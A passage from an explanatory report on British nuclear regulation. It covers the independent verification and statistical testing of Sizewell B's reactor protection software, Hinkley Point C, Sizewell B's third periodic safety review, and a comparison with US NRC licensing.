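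**Independent confidence-building** is a search for faults in the finished product by a team with no ties to the supplier. The team analyses the code, preferably with different methods from the supplier's, and reviews the production process and the tests. It should examine the final version, because later changes could introduce faults it would miss.

One leg can be somewhat weaker if the other is stronger, but both must be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the licensee has to correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. If the supplier's process had weaknesses, the licensee can compensate with extra analysis or tests, but it can't also count that work as independent evidence.

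None of this calculates a failure probability. An inspector who accepts 1 in 10,000 is judging that the evidence as a whole is good enough to support that figure. Research published by ONR concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately, which is the main reason for asking for so many.

### How Nuclear Electric checked the code

Westinghouse supplied the primary system's software, most of it written in the programming language PL/M-86. Nuclear Electric then organised an assessment that took about as much effort as the development. In British defence projects, by comparison, independent assessment might take a few per cent of the development budget. Welbourne quotes 250 person-years for the whole demonstration, or more than half a working day for every line of code. He adds that the British regulators had learnt from Canada, where the authorities demanded extensive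 extra evidence when Darlington's software was already well advanced.

Engineers reviewed the documents and the code and traced each requirement through to the program. They also used MALPAS, a static analysis tool that examines a program without running it. MALPAS works on a translation of the source code into its own language. It looks for paths that the program can never take and variables that the program uses before setting them, and it works out what each section of code does to its inputs. An analyst can compare the result with the specification. In the pump example, the specification requires a trip at 87% flow or below. If the code trips only below 87%, the analysis would expose the missing case at exactly 87%, which an ordinary set of tests might never cover.

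*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how the software was analysed after it had been written. Programs are easier to analyse when they are written with analysis in mind. The tools of the time handled only some features of a programming language and dealt poorly with concurrent processes, and translating the program for analysis could introduce errors. Static analysis also cannot show that the specification is correct.

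A compiler turns the source code into the machine code that the plant's computers run. At Sizewell B, this machine code sits in read-only memory chips. A faulty compiler could add an error that does not appear in the source, so Nuclear Electric's engineers compared the contents of the chips with the source code. ONR now expects a similar check for the systems most important to safety. An analyst can do it by converting the machine code back into a form that can be proved mathematically equivalent to the source.

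For the dynamic tests, engineers ran the program on a representative set of the plant's equipment. Tooley and Stokes (1992) set out the plan in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*. A test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates supplied simulated plant signals that followed randomly varied paths into a fault. These tests could catch timing errors and faulty interactions between hardware and software, which static analysis tends to miss.

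### The dispute of 1992 and 1993

According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety feared while this work was going on that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system did not cover every fault. The NII asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure.

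The British Computer Society followed in January 1993 with an open letter. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that the society called dependence on every item in a 100,000-line program "unsatisfactory" and found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification. The society also suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the safety case did not depend on perfect software. By March the company had decided that the letter required no changes. According to Hansard, the NII considered that its assessment already covered the letter's points.

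Nuclear Electric's reply was sound for frequent faults, because the hardware system would back up the software. It was less complete for rarer faults, for which the primary system had no equivalent back-up. For these, the safety case relied on the faults' low frequency and on the claim of 1 in 1,000, so the committee's concern about coverage was harder to answer than the complaint about the program's length.

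### How many tests are enough

Statistical testing is the one form of evidence that leads directly to a number. If a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true figure is better than *p*, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 99% confidence this is close to 4.6/*p*. Littlewood and colleagues put the average time for a test on the Sizewell B harness at about five minutes, which gives these totals for one harness running day and night:

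| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests without failure for 99% confidence | Time on one harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 38 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

Confidence here means that a system no better than the claimed figure would pass all the tests at most 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing 46,050 tests, a system must fail no more than about once in 440,000 demands, which is far better than the claim. Darlington's engineers ran about 10,000 successful random trips on a system with a claim of 1 in 10,000. If the trips were representative, the same formula gives 63% confidence in that claim.

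The formula also depends on three assumptions, and each can fail.

The tests must resemble the demands the plant will produce, in the same proportions. If the testers overlook a type of fault that accounts for one demand in 1,000, and the program always fails on it, the true probability of failure is at least 1 in 1,000 even after a million successful tests. The Ariane 5 rocket had a similar problem when software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions outside its design. Each test must also start with the system in the same state, or a fault that builds up over time may distort the results.

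Every test result must be judged correctly. If the checker detects only half of the failures, 46,050 apparent successes support a claimed failure probability of about 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. An independent model of the correct response is expensive to build, and if it is based on the same mistaken specification as the software, it will not detect the resulting errors.

The software must stay the same throughout the tests. When a test exposes a fault, the engineers correct it and the count of tests starts again, because the corrected program is a new one.

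*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes tests by EDF, the French company that now runs Britain's nuclear power stations. Engineers ran more than 3,000 random tests on a device that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. It missed some changes just beyond the limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. Earlier, extensive testing had not covered this fault. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures. The device's required reliability was far less demanding than that of a reactor protection system.

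Researchers at Bristol have proposed running the software on simulated hardware so that many tests can run at once. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, written to demonstrate the value of the university's research, suggests that this could overcome the present limits. It would save time, but choosing the demands and checking the results would be no easier, and the testers would also have to show that the simulated hardware behaves like the real hardware.

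### Hinkley Point C

EDF is building two EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. The EPR uses several computer-based control and protection systems, and during Generic Design Assessment the regulators required a non-computerised back-up safety system. ONR also asked the vendors to justify their reliability figures for the systems, both separately and in combination. The same argument arose over Sizewell B. Under TAG-046, ONR now expects a simple hardware system wherever a licensee needs better than 1 in 10,000 for protection against a large release. The guide allows a second computer-based system in special cases, but treats the independence of two complex programs as an open question.

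The independent checks also follow the approach used at Sizewell B. In 2017 EDF planned 50,000 statistical tests on the final release of the protection software, slightly more than the formula requires to support a figure of 1 in 10,000. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to analyse the code with MALPAS. Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof yet with the tool, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020). It has to finish the analysis before fuel is loaded into the reactors.

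ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) reports that the licensee had reduced the factory tests of the first software version to a "debugging" exercise. The licensee had told ONR beforehand, did not intend to use the results in its safety case, and undertook to resolve the anomalies in a later release. The inspector still recorded a procedural non-compliance, because poor control of the tests could affect later changes to a safety system.

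By March 2024 Framatome, the French supplier, was testing the second version, effectively the one for delivery to the site, at Erlangen in Germany. ONR sampled the test team's qualifications, the procedures and some of the results, and took no formal action. The inspector planned to review the test records later and asked for small improvements in how the team tracked comments on its procedures. The 2024 inspection gives more confidence in how the tests were run than the 2021 one did, but neither establishes how reliable the software is. If a fault leads to another release, EDF will have to show which of its earlier evidence still applies.

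### Programmable systems in the 2026 draft

The draft SAPs replace ESS.27 with a much shorter principle, EDS.21, which calls for "appropriate measures" against systematic faults. EDS.21 covers programmable logic as well as software, but this changes little because TAG-046 already treats chips configured with a programming language like software.

EDS.21 replaces "production excellence" with "a good production approach", still based on recognised standards and quality management. It keeps independent assessment but drops ESS.27's call for "complete, and preferably diverse" checking. Under ONR's new wording, the extent of the assessment and the independence of the assessors depend on the reliability claim. EDS.21 also omits the instruction to test every function, the demand for compensating measures and the recommendation to use statistical testing. It states explicitly that a designer can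 use diverse systems to lower the reliability target for each. It mentions different technologies only as an example of diversity, so it does not rule out a second computer.

The practical effect depends on TAG-046, whose next major review was due in December 2026. If ONR keeps the detail in that guide, inspectors can keep asking for the same evidence. If it shortens the guide in the same way, the supplier of a new reactor will have a stronger case for leaving out tens of thousands of tests. A change would help Hinkley Point C less, because TAG-046 advises inspectors to agree the methods early and keep them fixed throughout a project.

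## Ten-yearly safety reviews and the contrast with prescriptive licensing

Sizewell B began generating in February 1995, and EDF hopes to run it until 2055. Over sixty years, parts of a plant wear out, the sea rises, and accidents elsewhere expose faults that the designers never considered. Standards for new reactors change as a result, and a regulator has to decide how far an old plant must meet them. Britain requires the licensee to compare the plant with modern standards about every ten years and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. The United States mostly holds a plant to the rules under which it was licensed, and the regulator has to justify adding to them.

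### How a periodic safety review works

LC15 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for "the periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". Licensees do this mainly through the periodic safety review (PSR). LC15 sets no interval for these reviews, and the usual ten years comes from international guidance. A PSR is meant to show whether the licensee has good grounds for running the plant for another decade. It does not renew the site licence, which in Britain has no expiry date.

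The licensee first sets the scope and method, then works through the 14 "safety factors" in SSG-25, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several concern the plant itself, including its design, present condition and ageing. Others cover the safety analysis, operating experience, the organisation and its staff, emergency planning and radioactive discharges. Reviewers walk round the plant, read the maintenance records, and compare the design and the analysis with current codes.

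Suppose a new standard calls for two different shutdown signals for every frequent fault, but the imaginary reactor in the pump example has only the low-flow signal. The reviewers record a gap. The licensee then has to fit a second signal, based on pump speed, if that is reasonably practicable.

The licensee ranks the gaps by importance to nuclear safety. At Sizewell B, EDF must resolve Category A problems before ONR's decision. Category B covers other significant problems, each with its own timescale, and minor matters go into normal work. After its usual internal checks, the licensee sends the review to ONR about a year before the decision is due. ONR's specialists each assess a sample in their own field. ONR then gives its view, in a decision letter, on whether the review is adequate and supports ten more years of operation.

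### Sizewell B's third review

ONR accepted Sizewell B's second ten-yearly review in January 2015, clearing the station to run until 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B cleared for continued operation*. EDF began the third review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. EDF identified no Category A problems, 42 in Category B and 295 lesser ones, and concluded that the station was safe to run until 2035.

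ONR was less satisfied. Its *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) brings together 15 specialist assessments. ONR judged the review adequate in 12 of them, including all those on engineering, and inadequate in the other three, which covered fault studies, internal hazards and external hazards.

On fault studies, EDF had not shown that it had compared its design basis analysis with modern standards. It argued that the safety case written for start-up thirty years earlier was still essentially fit for purpose, and that previous reviews had checked it against the standards of their day. The inspector did not accept this as evidence of how the analysis compared with present standards. EDF had also failed to review how it selected fault sequences for analysis, or how the results reached the documents that operators use.

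On external hazards, EDF had not properly re-estimated the 1-in-10,000-year coastal flood, rainstorm and heatwave, and had given limited attention to climate change, even though it wants to run the plant until 2055. EDF had also not finished some high-priority work from the second review on internal hazards, meaning fires, floods and similar events inside the station. This work concerned flooding from the essential service water system and the condition of that system's pipes in a tunnel. Under ONR's guidance at the time, licensees had two years from the decision date to complete improvements, unless they could make a strong case for longer. For the second review, that period ended in January 2017, eight years before ONR's report.

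ONR raised 16 findings that required further work.

| Subject | Findings | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic safety analysis | 5 | Better models of internal fires and burst pressure parts, updated estimates of releases and their effects |
| Internal and external hazards | 4 | A systematic review of the hazards case, an approach to climate change, plans for the overdue work on flooding |
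| Fault studies | 2 | A full comparison with modern standards, and a review of the claim that large or early releases are "practically eliminated" |
| Structural integrity | 2 | A new look at a coolant pump casing repaired at the start of its life, and at metal fatigue |
| Radiological protection | 1 | Ways to reduce radioactivity in the reactor's cooling circuit |
| Leadership and management | 1 | Ranking and fixing a staffing problem that EDF had identified |
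| EDF's review process | 1 | More frequent reviews considered, and the causes of delay examined |

Five of the findings concern probabilistic safety analysis, although the inspector judged the review of that area adequate. An "adequate" review may therefore leave a lot of work to do.

ONR concluded that EDF's arrangements under LC15 were inadequate. In a decision letter that was also an enforcement letter, it required EDF to resubmit two reports, one on deterministic analysis and one on hazards. Inspectors saw no immediate safety reason to shut the reactor down, but ONR declined to judge whether the reactor was suitable for operation to 2035 until it received the new reports.

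The lack of an immediate concern is only moderately reassuring, because the fault studies inspector assessed the review and not the safety case behind it, and the internal hazards inspector relied on a sample. However, most of the failures were in checking and documentation, and a proper comparison may show that the plant needs few changes.

The ten-year deadline made EDF list 337 problems and gave ONR a set time to check whether thirty-year-old analysis was still good enough. It did much less to get the resulting work done. EDF also repeated mistakes that ONR had pointed out in reviews of EDF's gas-cooled reactors. EDF reviews the safety cases for those stations at intervals during the ten years, but at Sizewell B it left the whole job to the periodic safety review (PSR).

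### What has happened since

Outsiders can learn little about EDF's progress. ONR (2026) recorded no enforcement action at Sizewell B between April and June 2026 and did not mention the resubmission. The same is true of its three previous quarterly reports. In July, ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) recommended letting the reactor restart after refuelling, based on that summer's maintenance and inspections. During the shutdown, an alarm had suggested a loose part in a steam generator. EDF found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarm, and ONR accepted its argument that the existing safety case covered a restart.

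EDF and the government had meanwhile agreed terms for running Sizewell B to 2055, with £800 million of refurbishment. World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026) quotes ONR as saying that the extension needs no formal permission, but that the station needs a valid safety case to operate, which EDF would probably have to update. ONR's earlier *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025) found nothing significant to rule out the extension but identified possible gaps in EDF's assessment of the risks.

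The next annual report came out on 8 October 2026. nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) quotes the report on "the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B", one of several reasons why the Chief Nuclear Inspector wanted stronger delivery from the industry. The report covers 2025/26, so it may not reflect work that EDF did over the summer. ONR plans an inspection by January 2028 to check how promptly EDF is dealing with the problems, and the next review is still due for submission in January 2034.

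### How the United States licenses a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors under detailed federal regulations, but the 55 general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of those regulations are fairly broad. Criterion 35, for example, requires "abundant" emergency core cooling that still works after any single failure.

Other rules are much more specific. Section 50.46 deals with a broken pipe that drains water from the reactor. Without enough water, the zirconium cladding around the fuel reacts with steam, which makes it brittle and produces heat and hydrogen. The applicant must calculate the effects of a range of breaks and show that:

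- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C);
- oxidation affects no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the hydrogen produced is no more than 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool, and cooling can continue for as long as necessary.

The applicant can use cautious assumptions that the NRC prescribes, such as 20% more residual heat than a 1971 standard predicts, or, since 1988, a realistic model with an allowance for uncertainty. A calculated temperature of 1,150°C meets the first limit, and the applicant does not have to show that lowering the temperature to 1,050°C would cost too much. A British inspector could raise that question.

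NRC staff assess the application using the Standard Review Plan, which lists what to examine in each chapter and what to accept. The plan and the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable methods, are both guidance. An applicant may depart from the plan if it identifies and justifies the differences.

### The fixed licensing basis and the backfit rule

A plant's licensing basis consists of the regulations that apply to it and its licensee's written commitments. The licensee can alter the plant without NRC approval if the change passes a set of tests, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents.

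Before the NRC imposes a new requirement on an existing plant, the backfit rule (section 50.109) normally requires it to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC does not need this justification to enforce an existing rule or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider cost in deciding what protection was adequate.

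The effects can last for decades. In 1992 the Commission decided not to apply the general design criteria to plants with construction permits issued before May 1971. After Fukushima, NRC staff proposed filtered vents for American boiling water reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The benefits the staff could quantify did not cover the cost, so they also relied on qualitative arguments. The Commission ordered stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 it rejected a rulemaking that would have considered filters further.

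In a 2025 finding, ONR asked EDF to plan for delays to its filtered venting project at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. The British approach produced a commitment that the American one did not, but the filter will provide no protection until it is finished.

An American operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The safety review for renewal focuses on the ageing of long-lived passive parts, such as the reactor vessel, and on calculations that assumed a 40-year life. The rest of the licensing basis carries over. World Nuclear News reports that some pressurised water reactors have permission to run for 80 years.

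### Why the NRC does not require periodic safety reviews

The NRC has argued in its reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that continuous oversight serves the same purpose as a PSR. It stations inspectors permanently at every plant, analyses operating experience, and can issue orders or new rules whenever a problem appears, without waiting for a ten-yearly review.

Continuous oversight is weaker when standards improve gradually and no event prompts anyone to re-examine the whole plant. Fukushima was such an event, and in 2012 the NRC told every plant to re-estimate its flood and earthquake hazards with present-day methods. At many plants, the new flood estimates exceeded the design basis. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect plants against the new estimates, leaving the staff to deal with plants individually. British licensees are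 supposed to repeat this exercise every ten years, but the reviews can still be poor, as EDF's review of external hazards at Sizewell B was.

### American rules move towards goals

Many American rules assume a water-cooled reactor. Limits on zirconium cladding, for example, have little relevance to a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. In 2019 Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to create a framework for any reactor technology. The NRC's proposal of October 2024, known as Part 53, sets out safety objectives and gives risk analysis a central role in showing that a design meets them. This approach is much closer to British goal-setting than the older regulations are.

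In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations more generally, with final rules due by November 2026. The order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and stricter limits on the design changes the NRC can demand during construction. It also told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that radiation risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. ONR still uses that assumption to convert doses into risks.

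### What the two systems demand of operators and regulators

The American system is more predictable where it has rules that fit the design. The designer of a water-cooled reactor knows the cladding limits before starting the design. A British designer has less certainty, because a design that meets good practice may still need further measures if they are reasonably practicable. Mike Finnerty, the Chief Nuclear Inspector, has acknowledged the problem. S&P Global's *‘Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026) quotes him on the need for regulators to "deliver increased certainty".

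The advantage is smaller for a novel design. ONR can assess a molten salt reactor without waiting for new regulations, but there is less established practice to cite, so the developer has to justify more of the safety case from first principles. The NRC can also adapt its older framework. Its staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, less than two years after the company applied to build it.

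ONR depends more on the judgement of individual inspectors than the NRC, which puts much of its expertise into writing rules and checking calculations with its own computer models. At Sizewell B, ONR's specialists judged three parts of the third review inadequate after EDF's own assurance team and nuclear safety committee had both considered it and the committee had supported it. Licensees could not rely on that kind of check if ONR were short of experienced specialists.

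The burden of proof in Britain and the United States differs mainly after a plant has its licence. In both countries the applicant has to show that a new reactor is safe enough. In Britain the burden stays with the licensee, which must demonstrate that it meets relevant good practice, according to the UK government's *10th CNS uk national report*. If ONR prosecutes under the 1974 Act, the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In the United States an operator that complies with its licensing basis can usually wait for the NRC to justify a change. This gives investors more certainty, but old plants improve more slowly.

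In practice the systems overlap. British licensees rely heavily on codes and established methods, and the safety case for the EPR uses almost the same cladding limits as section 50.46. American operators use risk analysis to justify changes to their plants. NRC guidance generally treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small, but the operator must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

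This common ground makes it easier for regulators to use each other's work. ONR signed a cooperation agreement with the NRC and the Canadian regulator in 2024, and in September 2025 the British and American governments agreed to make more use of each other's reactor assessments. If the NRC has checked that the cladding stays below 1,204°C, ONR should seldom need to repeat the calculation. ONR would still have to decide whether conditions at a British site are the same and whether the licensee could reasonably do more, a question the NRC may never have considered.

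### Does the British approach cost more?

The Taskforce called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and Fingleton attributed part of the high cost to regulation. In January 2024 Stuart Crooks, then managing director of EDF's Hinkley Point C, said that adapting the EPR to British regulations had required 7,000 substantial design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

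Some of the changes, such as the non-computerised back-up system, clearly followed from regulators' demands. But a count of changes does not show what each one cost or whether it improved safety. It can also be hard to separate the regulator's demands from the buyer's. Sizewell B has four emergency diesel generators, while the American plants it was based on have two each. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ordered the station, had to satisfy its own safety guidelines as well as the inspectorate.

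Comparisons between countries have to allow for wages, finance and builders' experience. The EPRs in Finland and France, which did not have to satisfy ONR, were also very late. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) reports delays of up to 14 years on projects with this design and finds that no comparable station anywhere has been built on time and on budget. Sizewell C will copy the Hinkley design, so it should avoid most of the work of adapting the EPR to Britain, but it will have to pay for the extra steel and concrete. The committee still gives its estimated construction cost as £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion.

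Fixed rules have not prevented cost overruns and delays in the United States. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion and started about seven years late. During construction, inspectors found that reinforcing steel in the foundations did not match the approved design, and the builders had to wait for a licence amendment before pouring the concrete. Regulation probably adds to British costs, but these comparisons do not show how much of that is due to the goal-setting approach.

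### Is either system safer?

No data show that one system produces safer plants than the other. Severe accidents are so rare that even a tenfold difference in safety could go undetected for generations. If every reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, Britain's nine operating reactors would have one such accident about every 1,100 years on average, and the roughly 94 in the United States would have about one a century.

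The fleets also differ in that eight of the nine British reactors are gas-cooled, while American power reactors are water-cooled. The closest match is between Sizewell B and two American plants of related design, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. Analysts could compare the three plants' calculated risks, but they would first have to run the same faults and hazards through the same models. Parts of Sizewell B's analysis are also among those that ONR told EDF to update.
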